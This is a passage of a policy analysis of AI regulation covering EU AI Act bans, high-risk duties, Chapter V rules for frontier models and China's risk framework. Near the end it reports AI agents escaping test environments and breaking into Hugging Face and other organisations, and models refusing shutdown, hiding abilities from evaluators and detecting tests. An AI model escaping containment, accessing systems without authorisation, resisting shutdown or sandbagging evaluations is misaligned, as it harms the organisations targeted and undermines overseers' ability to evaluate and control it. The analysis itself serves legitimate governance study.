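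On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission also published draft guidelines on the new bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

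Both sides of the argument can cite these additions. Lawmakers did not treat the original list as complete, and they filled a gap less than two years after the first bans took effect. Yet they thought it necessary to name the practice, citing an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition", even though the same conduct could already break criminal and other laws. This suggests they did not expect general law to deal with the tools well enough.

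### Whether escaping a ban makes a use lawful

The Act's apparent loopholes for recorded footage, fraud software and late-night offers are not permissions. Under Article 5(8), the bans do not affect prohibitions in other EU law. Recital 63 states that classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is lawful under other EU or national law, and gives the detection of people's emotional states as an example.

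So the lawyers' inference doesn't work as a rule for reading the Act. The supermarket that scans shoppers' faces can't defend itself by saying that Article 5 bans only the police from doing so. EU data protection law generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which few shoppers will have given. The same law also limits credit scoring. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under that law if a lender relies heavily on the score.

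But Article 5(8) and recital 63 only preserve duties that already exist in other law, so they add nothing where that law is weak, as with the retailer's truthful late-night offers. A recital can help a court interpret the Act, but it can't impose a duty by itself. Neither text affects the critics' claim about attention, since a compliance department may still concentrate on the practices that carry the largest fines.

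Fry argues that some AI technologies involve uncertainties whose probability and impact nobody can calculate. Legislators had to decide in advance which uses belonged in Annex III, and an unforeseen use falls into the lowest tier by default. The Commission can propose changes to the list, but until the list changes, the maker of an unlisted system has no duty under the Act to investigate whether its product is dangerous.

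National governments may not be free to fill such gaps themselves. According to recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. It allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification and more protection for workers whose employers use AI. A government would have a harder time requiring makers of shopping assistants to assess and reduce manipulation. It could present the rule as consumer protection, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also limits how far national rules can exceed the EU's own. Leaving such a use off the Act's lists may therefore make it harder for anyone but the EU to regulate it.

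## What the EU's high-risk duties demand and whether they are in force

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are the best legal evidence for the proponents' reply, because they bind companies whose systems are not banned. The maker of a high-risk system must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and continue to check for risks after the system is sold. However, most of these requirements do not apply yet. The first bans took effect in February 2025, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

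### A hiring system from design to sale

Suppose a software company builds a system that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and trains it on ten years of employers' past decisions. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment and it profiles people. Once the duties apply, the company will have to do a lot before it can sell the system.

Article 10 requires the company to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to examine it for bias. Past recruiters may have rejected people with long employment gaps, many of whom had been ill or raising children. To find out whether the system disadvantages disabled applicants, the company may need health data, which EU data protection law restricts. The EU's July amendments allow the company to use such data only if nothing else, including synthetic data, would do, and require it to delete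 the data once it has corrected the bias.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting the bottom half of the ranking without reading any CVs. It must test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, such as school leavers applying for a first job.

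Suppose that in the tests the system shortlists 30% of applicants with an unbroken work history, but only 18% of equally qualified applicants with a gap. The company stops the software from reading employment dates, and the figures become 27% and 23%. A difference of four percentage points remains because other details, such as graduation year and the number of jobs since, can still reveal gaps.

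The other requirements mostly help people outside the company control and check the system. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits and override it (Article 14). The system must be appropriately accurate and secure (Article 15), and the company must state the system's accuracy in its instructions to employers (Article 13). The software must log events automatically (Article 12), and the company must compile technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11).

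Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. Companies may scale these procedures to their size if they still meet the level of protection the Act requires. The Act also lets small and medium-sized companies use simpler technical documentation, and the July amendments extended this option to somewhat larger ones.

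### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9(5) sets out what the company must do about the last four points. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The company must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must control any risks it cannot eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training.

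Suppose the company could cut the gap from four points to one by relabelling its training data by hand, which would take four months and cost €500,000. This is technically feasible. If the phrase "technically feasible" creates a duty of its own, the company has to relabel the data even if a four-point gap would have been acceptable, and Article 9(5) does not mention cost. That would be stricter than the British ALARP duty, which lets an employer refuse a grossly disproportionate expense. A company would prefer to read the phrase as a rule about the order of measures, with redesign before warnings, because it could then stop once the remaining risk was acceptable.

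The wording favours the stricter reading because it requires companies to ensure the reduction, not just consider it. But a company's lawyers would argue for a looser reading by citing Article 9(3), which limits the whole process to risks that the maker can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and Article 9(4), which refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

Scholars have disagreed with the drafters since before the Act passed about how far companies should have to reduce risks. The Commission's original proposal required them to do so "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this approach unworkable. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have allowed for reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. They also wanted guidance from regulators and more of a say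 for the people affected.

The final text added "technically feasible" and "reasonably", but no explicit comparison of costs and benefits. Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk using precaution, proportionality and ALARP. For the hiring system, this would mean weighing the €500,000 against the harm to applicants, with some bias towards spending it. That is probably the most workable reading, but ALARP doesn't appear in Article 9, and a court might take the words about feasibility more literally.

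Article 9(5) also doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company will make that judgment before the sale. If the system ranks 100,000 applicants with employment gaps each year, a shortlisting rate four percentage points lower means that 4,000 of them miss a shortlist they would otherwise have made. A company could easily regard four points as a good result, and the Act gives those applicants no part in the decision. This is the strongest reason for the involvement that Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended.

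Even so, Article 9 clearly sets a duty for systems that the Act does not prohibit. That duty would make just as much sense if the Act banned nothing, and on the stricter reading it requires more than meeting a minimum standard.

### Why most makers assess their own systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows that the maker does this alone in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, have a role only in biometrics and in products for which other EU law already involves them.

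Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The hiring company verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its design process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, marks the product and registers it in an EU database. No one outside the company has to read the analysis of the four-point gap unless a regulator asks for it.

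According to the Act's recitals, outside assessment should be limited at first because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but not of the different risks in areas such as hiring. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the work.

Self-assessment would be less worrying if companies had a precise benchmark, which harmonised standards are meant to provide. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and in July 2026 legislators were still citing the delay as a problem.

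Under Article 43, if neither a standard nor an official specification exists for a face-recognition system, its maker must have it assessed by a notified body. The maker of a hiring system can still do its own assessment in that case, using the Act's wording, such as "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable", as the test.

StandICT.eu, an EU-backed project on technical standards, describes a planned standard on AI risk management that covers risks to fundamental rights and treats defining the acceptable residual risk as a key task. A standard can require the hiring company to choose its threshold before testing and record its reasons. But it would not settle whether disabled applicants should put up with a four-point disadvantage, which is a political question that a technical committee is ill suited to answer.

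### What the employer must do

The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer. Under Article 26, a warehouse firm that buys the hiring system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the ranking, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk to applicants' rights, it must tell the maker and the regulator and stop using the system.

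The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that deployers must tell people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them, so the firm would have to tell its applicants. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists rights that would let a rejected applicant ask for an explanation of the decision or complain to a regulator.

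Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do if it does. A public hospital that bought the hiring system would have to do this assessment, but the warehouse firm would not, even though its applicants face the same software.

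### Fines for bans and fines for duties

The maximum fine for breaching a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EdLaw gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading a regulator. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies.

The July amendments extended part of this concession to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. The lower figure now caps their fines for breaching duties, but not for breaching bans. If the hiring company is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine for neglecting the high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €3 million, while its maximum for a banned practice stays at €35 million.

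Critics of red lines predict that compliance departments will concentrate on the listed bans, and the amendments have given departments at companies like this one a much stronger financial reason to do so. Still, laws ordinarily set higher fines for worse offences, and a €3 million fine would still hurt a company of that size.

### Who enforces the Act, and what they have done

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems that a company builds on its own model or integrates into a very large online platform. Which authority supervises a hiring tool can therefore depend on who built it and where it runs.

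On paper, the AI Office has considerable powers over these systems. Its officials can inspect premises, demand access to a system and make a company's promises legally binding. To force compliance, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. If a national authority sends it a well-founded suspicion, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

National enforcement started slowly. The Act's penalty rules began to apply only in August 2025, six months after the first bans. Member states also had to designate their authorities by then, but nearly a year later the amending regulation still mentioned the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". National authorities and the AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*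 (2026).

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced an investigation or fine under Article 5. Companies may have withdrawn banned products before anyone had to act, which would mean the bans worked, or regulators may have had too few staff to look. Authorities can also investigate without announcing it, although the AI Office must publish any decision in which it finds a breach.

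In the first known use of the Commission's investigative powers, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None concerned the bans or high-risk systems, which is weak evidence against the claim that bans absorb regulators' attention.

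Researchers and civil society groups had pressed for early action of this kind. Before the powers took effect, they wrote to the Commission that the regime's credibility depended on its willingness to impose penalties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, as saying that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She advised focusing on the few companies with the most capable models, which would leave the regulator less time to oversee hiring software.

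### The postponement

The original Act already scheduled the bans to apply 18 months before the duties for Annex III systems, and the amendments nearly doubled that gap.

| Rules | Original start | Current start | Months after the first bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 34 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 42 |

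The National Law Review confirms that the postponed uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Legislators left the right to an explanation on its original schedule but postponed the article that defines the high-risk systems it covers. An applicant who invoked the right now would face a dispute over whether it yet applies to any system.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If the hiring company sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling that model to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company planning a new hiring product for early 2028 therefore has a good reason to launch it a few months sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The bans have no exemption for older systems.

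#### Reasons for the delay

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by the current dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

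The official reasons for the delay are that standards, guidance and national authorities were not in place on time, and that complying without them would cost companies more. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council's presidency, said the deal would reduce "recurring administrative costs" and provide legal certainty, according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year pause in an open letter, saying the rules were unclear and overlapping.

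More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms in November 2025. They argued that the package, which the Commission presented as simplification, would dismantle protections for people's rights.

The argument for delay because standards are late has some force, since a small company with no standard to follow would have to pay lawyers to guess what "acceptable" means. But the duties don't legally depend on standards, and British employers have had a general duty to reduce risk since 1974. The argument for delay because authorities are late is weaker, since member states were responsible for setting up those authorities and then used their own lateness as a reason to let companies wait.

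#### What the gap means for the objection

The EU AI Act's bans already apply, but its main duties are not yet in force, even though proponents cite the Act as proof that red lines come with wider duties. Critics of red lines worry about this kind of gap, which will last almost three years for hiring systems.

The gap doesn't show that the bans caused the delay. Legislators adopted the bans and the duties in 2024, and bans can start sooner because a company needs no standard or assessor to stop doing something. Any law that combines the two will probably start with its bans. The amending regulation is more awkward for proponents. It gave companies 16 more months before the Annex III duties and brought in two new bans just over four months after it took effect. Public anger about nudification apps may be enough to explain this, but the amendment still shows that politicians can treat a ban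 as urgent while postponing the duties.

### The law that applies in the meantime

Even before December 2027, the warehouse firm must comply with EU data protection law, which generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer that automatically rejects the bottom half of the ranking would need one of the narrow exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. The 2023 court ruling on credit scores suggests that the ranking itself could count as a decision if recruiters rely on it heavily. The employer will probably also have to assess the risks to applicants' data rights before it starts ranking them.

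Equality law covers the four-point gap more directly. A neutral-looking criterion that puts disabled people or women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. But the applicant must first suspect that software ranked them and that it treated people like them worse. The AI Act's postponed duties would have given them much of that information. Under the amended Act, equality bodies can obtain a company's AI documentation through the market surveillance authority, but hiring companies do not have to write most of it yet. Equality claims usually target the employer, so the software company may have little reason to fix the model.

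National law or collective agreements may give workers further protection, which the Act expressly allows, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risk. The Commission used that law in January 2026 to open an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, months before legislators banned systems that generate such images.

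Product safety law protects patients much more than it protects job applicants. If a company sells the medicines chatbot as a medical device, existing law already requires it to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The company would have to address the double-dose error now, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. A general assistant that made the same error would probably not be covered by either medical device law or the AI Act's high-risk duties.

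## How the EU regulates the most capable models without banning any capability

Chapter V of the AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and agents. The EU did not postpone these rules. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

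Chapter V of the EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to find and manage the models' risks. Article 5 bans practices, but no provision of the Act forbids a model because of what it can do, such as design a pathogen or hack a bank. The new ban on intimate images comes closest, but a company may still sell a generator capable of making such images if its safeguards are adequate.

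### Which models, and what their makers must do

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The maker of a model above that threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the reference page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

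The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers only risks that meet three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread to the products that other companies build on the models.

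Article 55 gives the makers of these models four duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

All four duties apply even to models far from any campaigner's red line, and they would still have a purpose if the Act banned nothing, so they are duties below the line. Unlike the high-risk duties, they are already in force.

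Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

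### From identifying a risk to releasing the model

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It first has to identify the systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
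- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

These overlap heavily with IDAIS's Beijing red lines. But the company must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power.

The company then analyses each risk. For cyberattacks, it writes scenarios, such as a gang using the model to attack hospitals, and tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. Some tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected abilities. The company also estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, using words such as "moderate" if it has no credible number.

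Next, the company sets its risk acceptance criteria, the rules by which it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The company might choose the following tiers for cyberattacks:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a skilled attacker work faster | Refusals and filters |
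| 2 | Break into a small firm's network on its own | Identity checks and monitoring |
| 3 | Break into a bank's network on its own | Access only for vetted security teams |

The criteria must include a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and safeguards can fail. If the company places tier 3 at 10 successes in 20 simulated attacks on a bank, it might treat 7 as enough. A model that succeeds 6 times would then stay in tier 2. The company chooses the simulations and both thresholds. The model's score may also understate its abilities, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

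The company may proceed only if it judges each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever steps are needed, such as holding the model back or restricting access to it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report must include the company's test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. It is due by the day of release, though the AI Office can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

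The company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. If next year's model can break into the bank, the company has to apply its tier 3 safeguards and define a fourth tier. The highest tier therefore moves up as models improve, and the Code does not require the company to set a tier at which it would never release the model.

The Code's reliance on capabilities matches the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, whose co-author Markus Anderljung was one of the Code's vice-chairs. The Code has the same weakness compared with the British ALARP duty. Once a company has judged a risk acceptable, it must keep monitoring that risk but need not keep reducing it. The Code's recitals reduce this weakness a little by expecting companies to use at least state-of-the-art measures in many cases, so a safeguard that was good enough in 2025 may no longer be sufficient in 2027.

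### What the AI Office can do about lax criteria

A company could set tier 3 so high that no model would reach it for years. The AI Office would at least find out, because signatories must send it their full safety framework, including the criteria and the reasons for them, within five business days of confirming the framework. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that setting the criteria in advance limits their freedom to change them later. A company that lowered its standards would have to record the change and explain it to the AI Office.

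Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with Article 55, so the AI Office can still challenge a signatory's criteria. It has four main powers:

1. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and the Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq explains.
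3. The Commission can require the company to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion for breaching one of the Article 5 bans.

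These powers are substantial, but the AI Office has no official level of acceptable cyber risk to compare with the company's tiers. It would have to show that the company's criteria were inadequate for this model, using evidence that comes largely from the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, but the Code does not require companies to wait for an evaluation.

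The AI Office also needs the means to test models. In May 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect, it relied on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had already tested Mythos directly. The Commission now has a legal right to evaluate models, but in September it was still building secure environments for this.

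The Code's chairs had anticipated a staff shortage. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that the duties would apply only to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

### Risk management without a fixed limit

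Under the behaviour-based red lines that campaigners propose, an outside authority would decide what no system may do. For the most capable models, the EU has built much of the wider risk management that proponents of red lines refer to, but without the red lines. Randolph and Rotenberg argued that other duties have little effect unless "no go" is a possible outcome. Chapter V allows for that outcome because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the Commission decides case by case.

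#### The case that this is stronger

Chapter V covers risks that nobody has put on a list. Suppose a company finds that its new model is so much more persuasive than earlier ones that many lonely users cannot stop talking to it. None of the Beijing red lines forbids this, but under the Code the company would still have to consider whether the model posed a systemic risk to public mental health and, if so, reduce that risk to an acceptable level. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would make leading companies' practices safer by turning general legal duties into concrete standards.

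But the Act's definition of systemic risk excludes many ordinary harms. The medicines chatbot that tells patients to take a double dose may run on one of the most capable models, but weaker models make the same mistake. Its maker could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and the Code's chairs wanted the Commission to interpret the duties this narrowly. Chapter V therefore does little to protect these patients, though duties below the red line should cover them.

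#### The case that this is weaker

Chapter V doesn't rule out any outcome in advance. Two companies could release equally dangerous models under different criteria, and each could revise its criteria when a competitor moved ahead. Segerie's demand for "hard rules" is aimed at this kind of arrangement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has warned that competition may lead companies to release products they haven't tested enough.

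In an October interview, Virkkunen added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Chapter V has no such rule, and the company may release the system under it if it can defend its judgement that the safeguards make the risk acceptable.

The weaker case is more persuasive for mass-casualty weapons, because withdrawing a model after release may be too late. A fixed limit would be useful there even if the rest of Chapter V worked well. For harms that build up gradually, such as dependence on a persuasive chatbot, flexible duties are probably better than a ban, because regulators can tighten them as they get more evidence.

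### The first months of enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). More than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, took part in drafting it, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, but Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Refusing to sign doesn't release a company from Article 55.

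The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

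#### The incidents with AI agents

The requests came after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked real organisations during tests over the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

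Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. This deadline helps only if the company notices its model's involvement. In November Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Act excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model in a test, even if the model attacks someone outside the company.

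The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that the Code covers the whole life of a model, including the period before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, and the duty in Article 55 may not apply until the company puts the model on the market. The argument that the Act excludes a model would be much weaker if the model were already on the EU market. A red line in the Act would face the same problem unless it also covered unreleased models.

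The Commission has announced only requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, although *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office as investigating them. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests, and Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible.

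By early December 2026, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission does not appear to have restricted any model or fined any provider under Chapter V.

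## How China grades risk beneath its bottom lines

China's main guidance on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers risks from biased training data to systems that escape human control, and sorts them into five levels. Supporters of red lines could cite it as the kind of wider system they have in mind. But no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the framework. The Chinese rules that carry penalties deal mainly with what AI systems generate and how they treat users.

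### What "bottom line" means

Chinese officials often describe the aim of AI regulation as holding a bottom line (*dixian*). In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was committed to "the bottom line of security", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The term comes from general politics, where "bottom-line thinking" means preparing for the worst case. Officials also use "red line" (*hongxian*), usually for a limit they can measure. The best known is the requirement to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of farmland.

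A bottom line here is a minimum condition that the authorities promise to maintain, rather than a ban on a particular act. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version, calls for strictly holding the safety bottom line, which it explains as acting promptly on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. These risks range from fraud against one person to human extinction, but the framework doesn't specify which acts would breach the line.

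Another principle in the framework is closer to a red line, because it requires AI to remain under human control at all times. It also repeats Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for early-warning and emergency-response systems almost word for word, as the English text quoted by MIRI shows.

The lawyers' inference that whatever a list omits is allowed mostly doesn't apply to a bottom line this broad, because there is no list. The bottom line has a more serious form of the fault Wittes found in Anthropic's limits. A company can't tell in advance where the line is, and officials have wide freedom to decide where it is.

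### Three versions of the framework

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a version of the framework every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A CAC technical centre helped write version 3.0, along with companies and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

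The framework has modest legal status. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" to prepare for more detailed rules.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and systems, and application risks come from how people use them. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects on society such as lost jobs and heavy energy use.

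Each class of risk has a matching set of countermeasures. In version 2.0, the technical countermeasures included adversarial training, watermarks and kill switches. TC260 also added more than 30 instructions covering the stages of a system's life cycle. For example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and companies should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deploying a system.

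On paper, these measures are duties below China's bottom lines, because they would still make sense if China prohibited nothing. Version 3.0 lists hallucination, discrimination, inaccurate personal information, and robots that injure people or encourage emotional dependence. None of these risks depends on how close a model is to a catastrophic capability, so the Chinese list is much wider than the tiers the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice.

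The list is also broad for political reasons. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, notes that it includes threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". TC260 also counts other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A company following the framework would therefore be managing risks to the government as well as to the company's users.

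#### Loss of control

TC260 has taken loss of control seriously since Version 1.0, which raised the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. Version 3.0 adds reported cases of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

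TC260 offers less guidance on responding to the worst outcomes. Its principles call for active research into agreed guidelines on catastrophic risk, so these guidelines do not exist yet. The same passage makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

Version 3.0 is more specific about AI agents, with an appendix on managing their risks, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Under the appendix, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and clears any processes still running. These precautions apply to an agent that books meetings as well as to one that could attack a power grid.

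### Grading a chatbot

Version 1.0 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems. In version 2.0, TC260 set out a method for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC translates the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors.

The method requires a lot of judgement, as the example of the medicines chatbot that tells patients to take a double dose shows. Suppose three million people use the chatbot.

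| Factor | The chatbot | Likely effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Advises patients on doses | Raises it |
| Level of intelligence | Answers questions but takes no action itself | Lowers it |
| Scale of use | Three million people | Raises it |

The three factors alone do not produce a grade. A regulator who gave most weight to the medical setting could call the risk major. The company could answer that the risk is moderate because a pharmacist or a leaflet stands between the chatbot and the patient. To settle this, they would need to know how to weigh the factors and how many users count as a large number.

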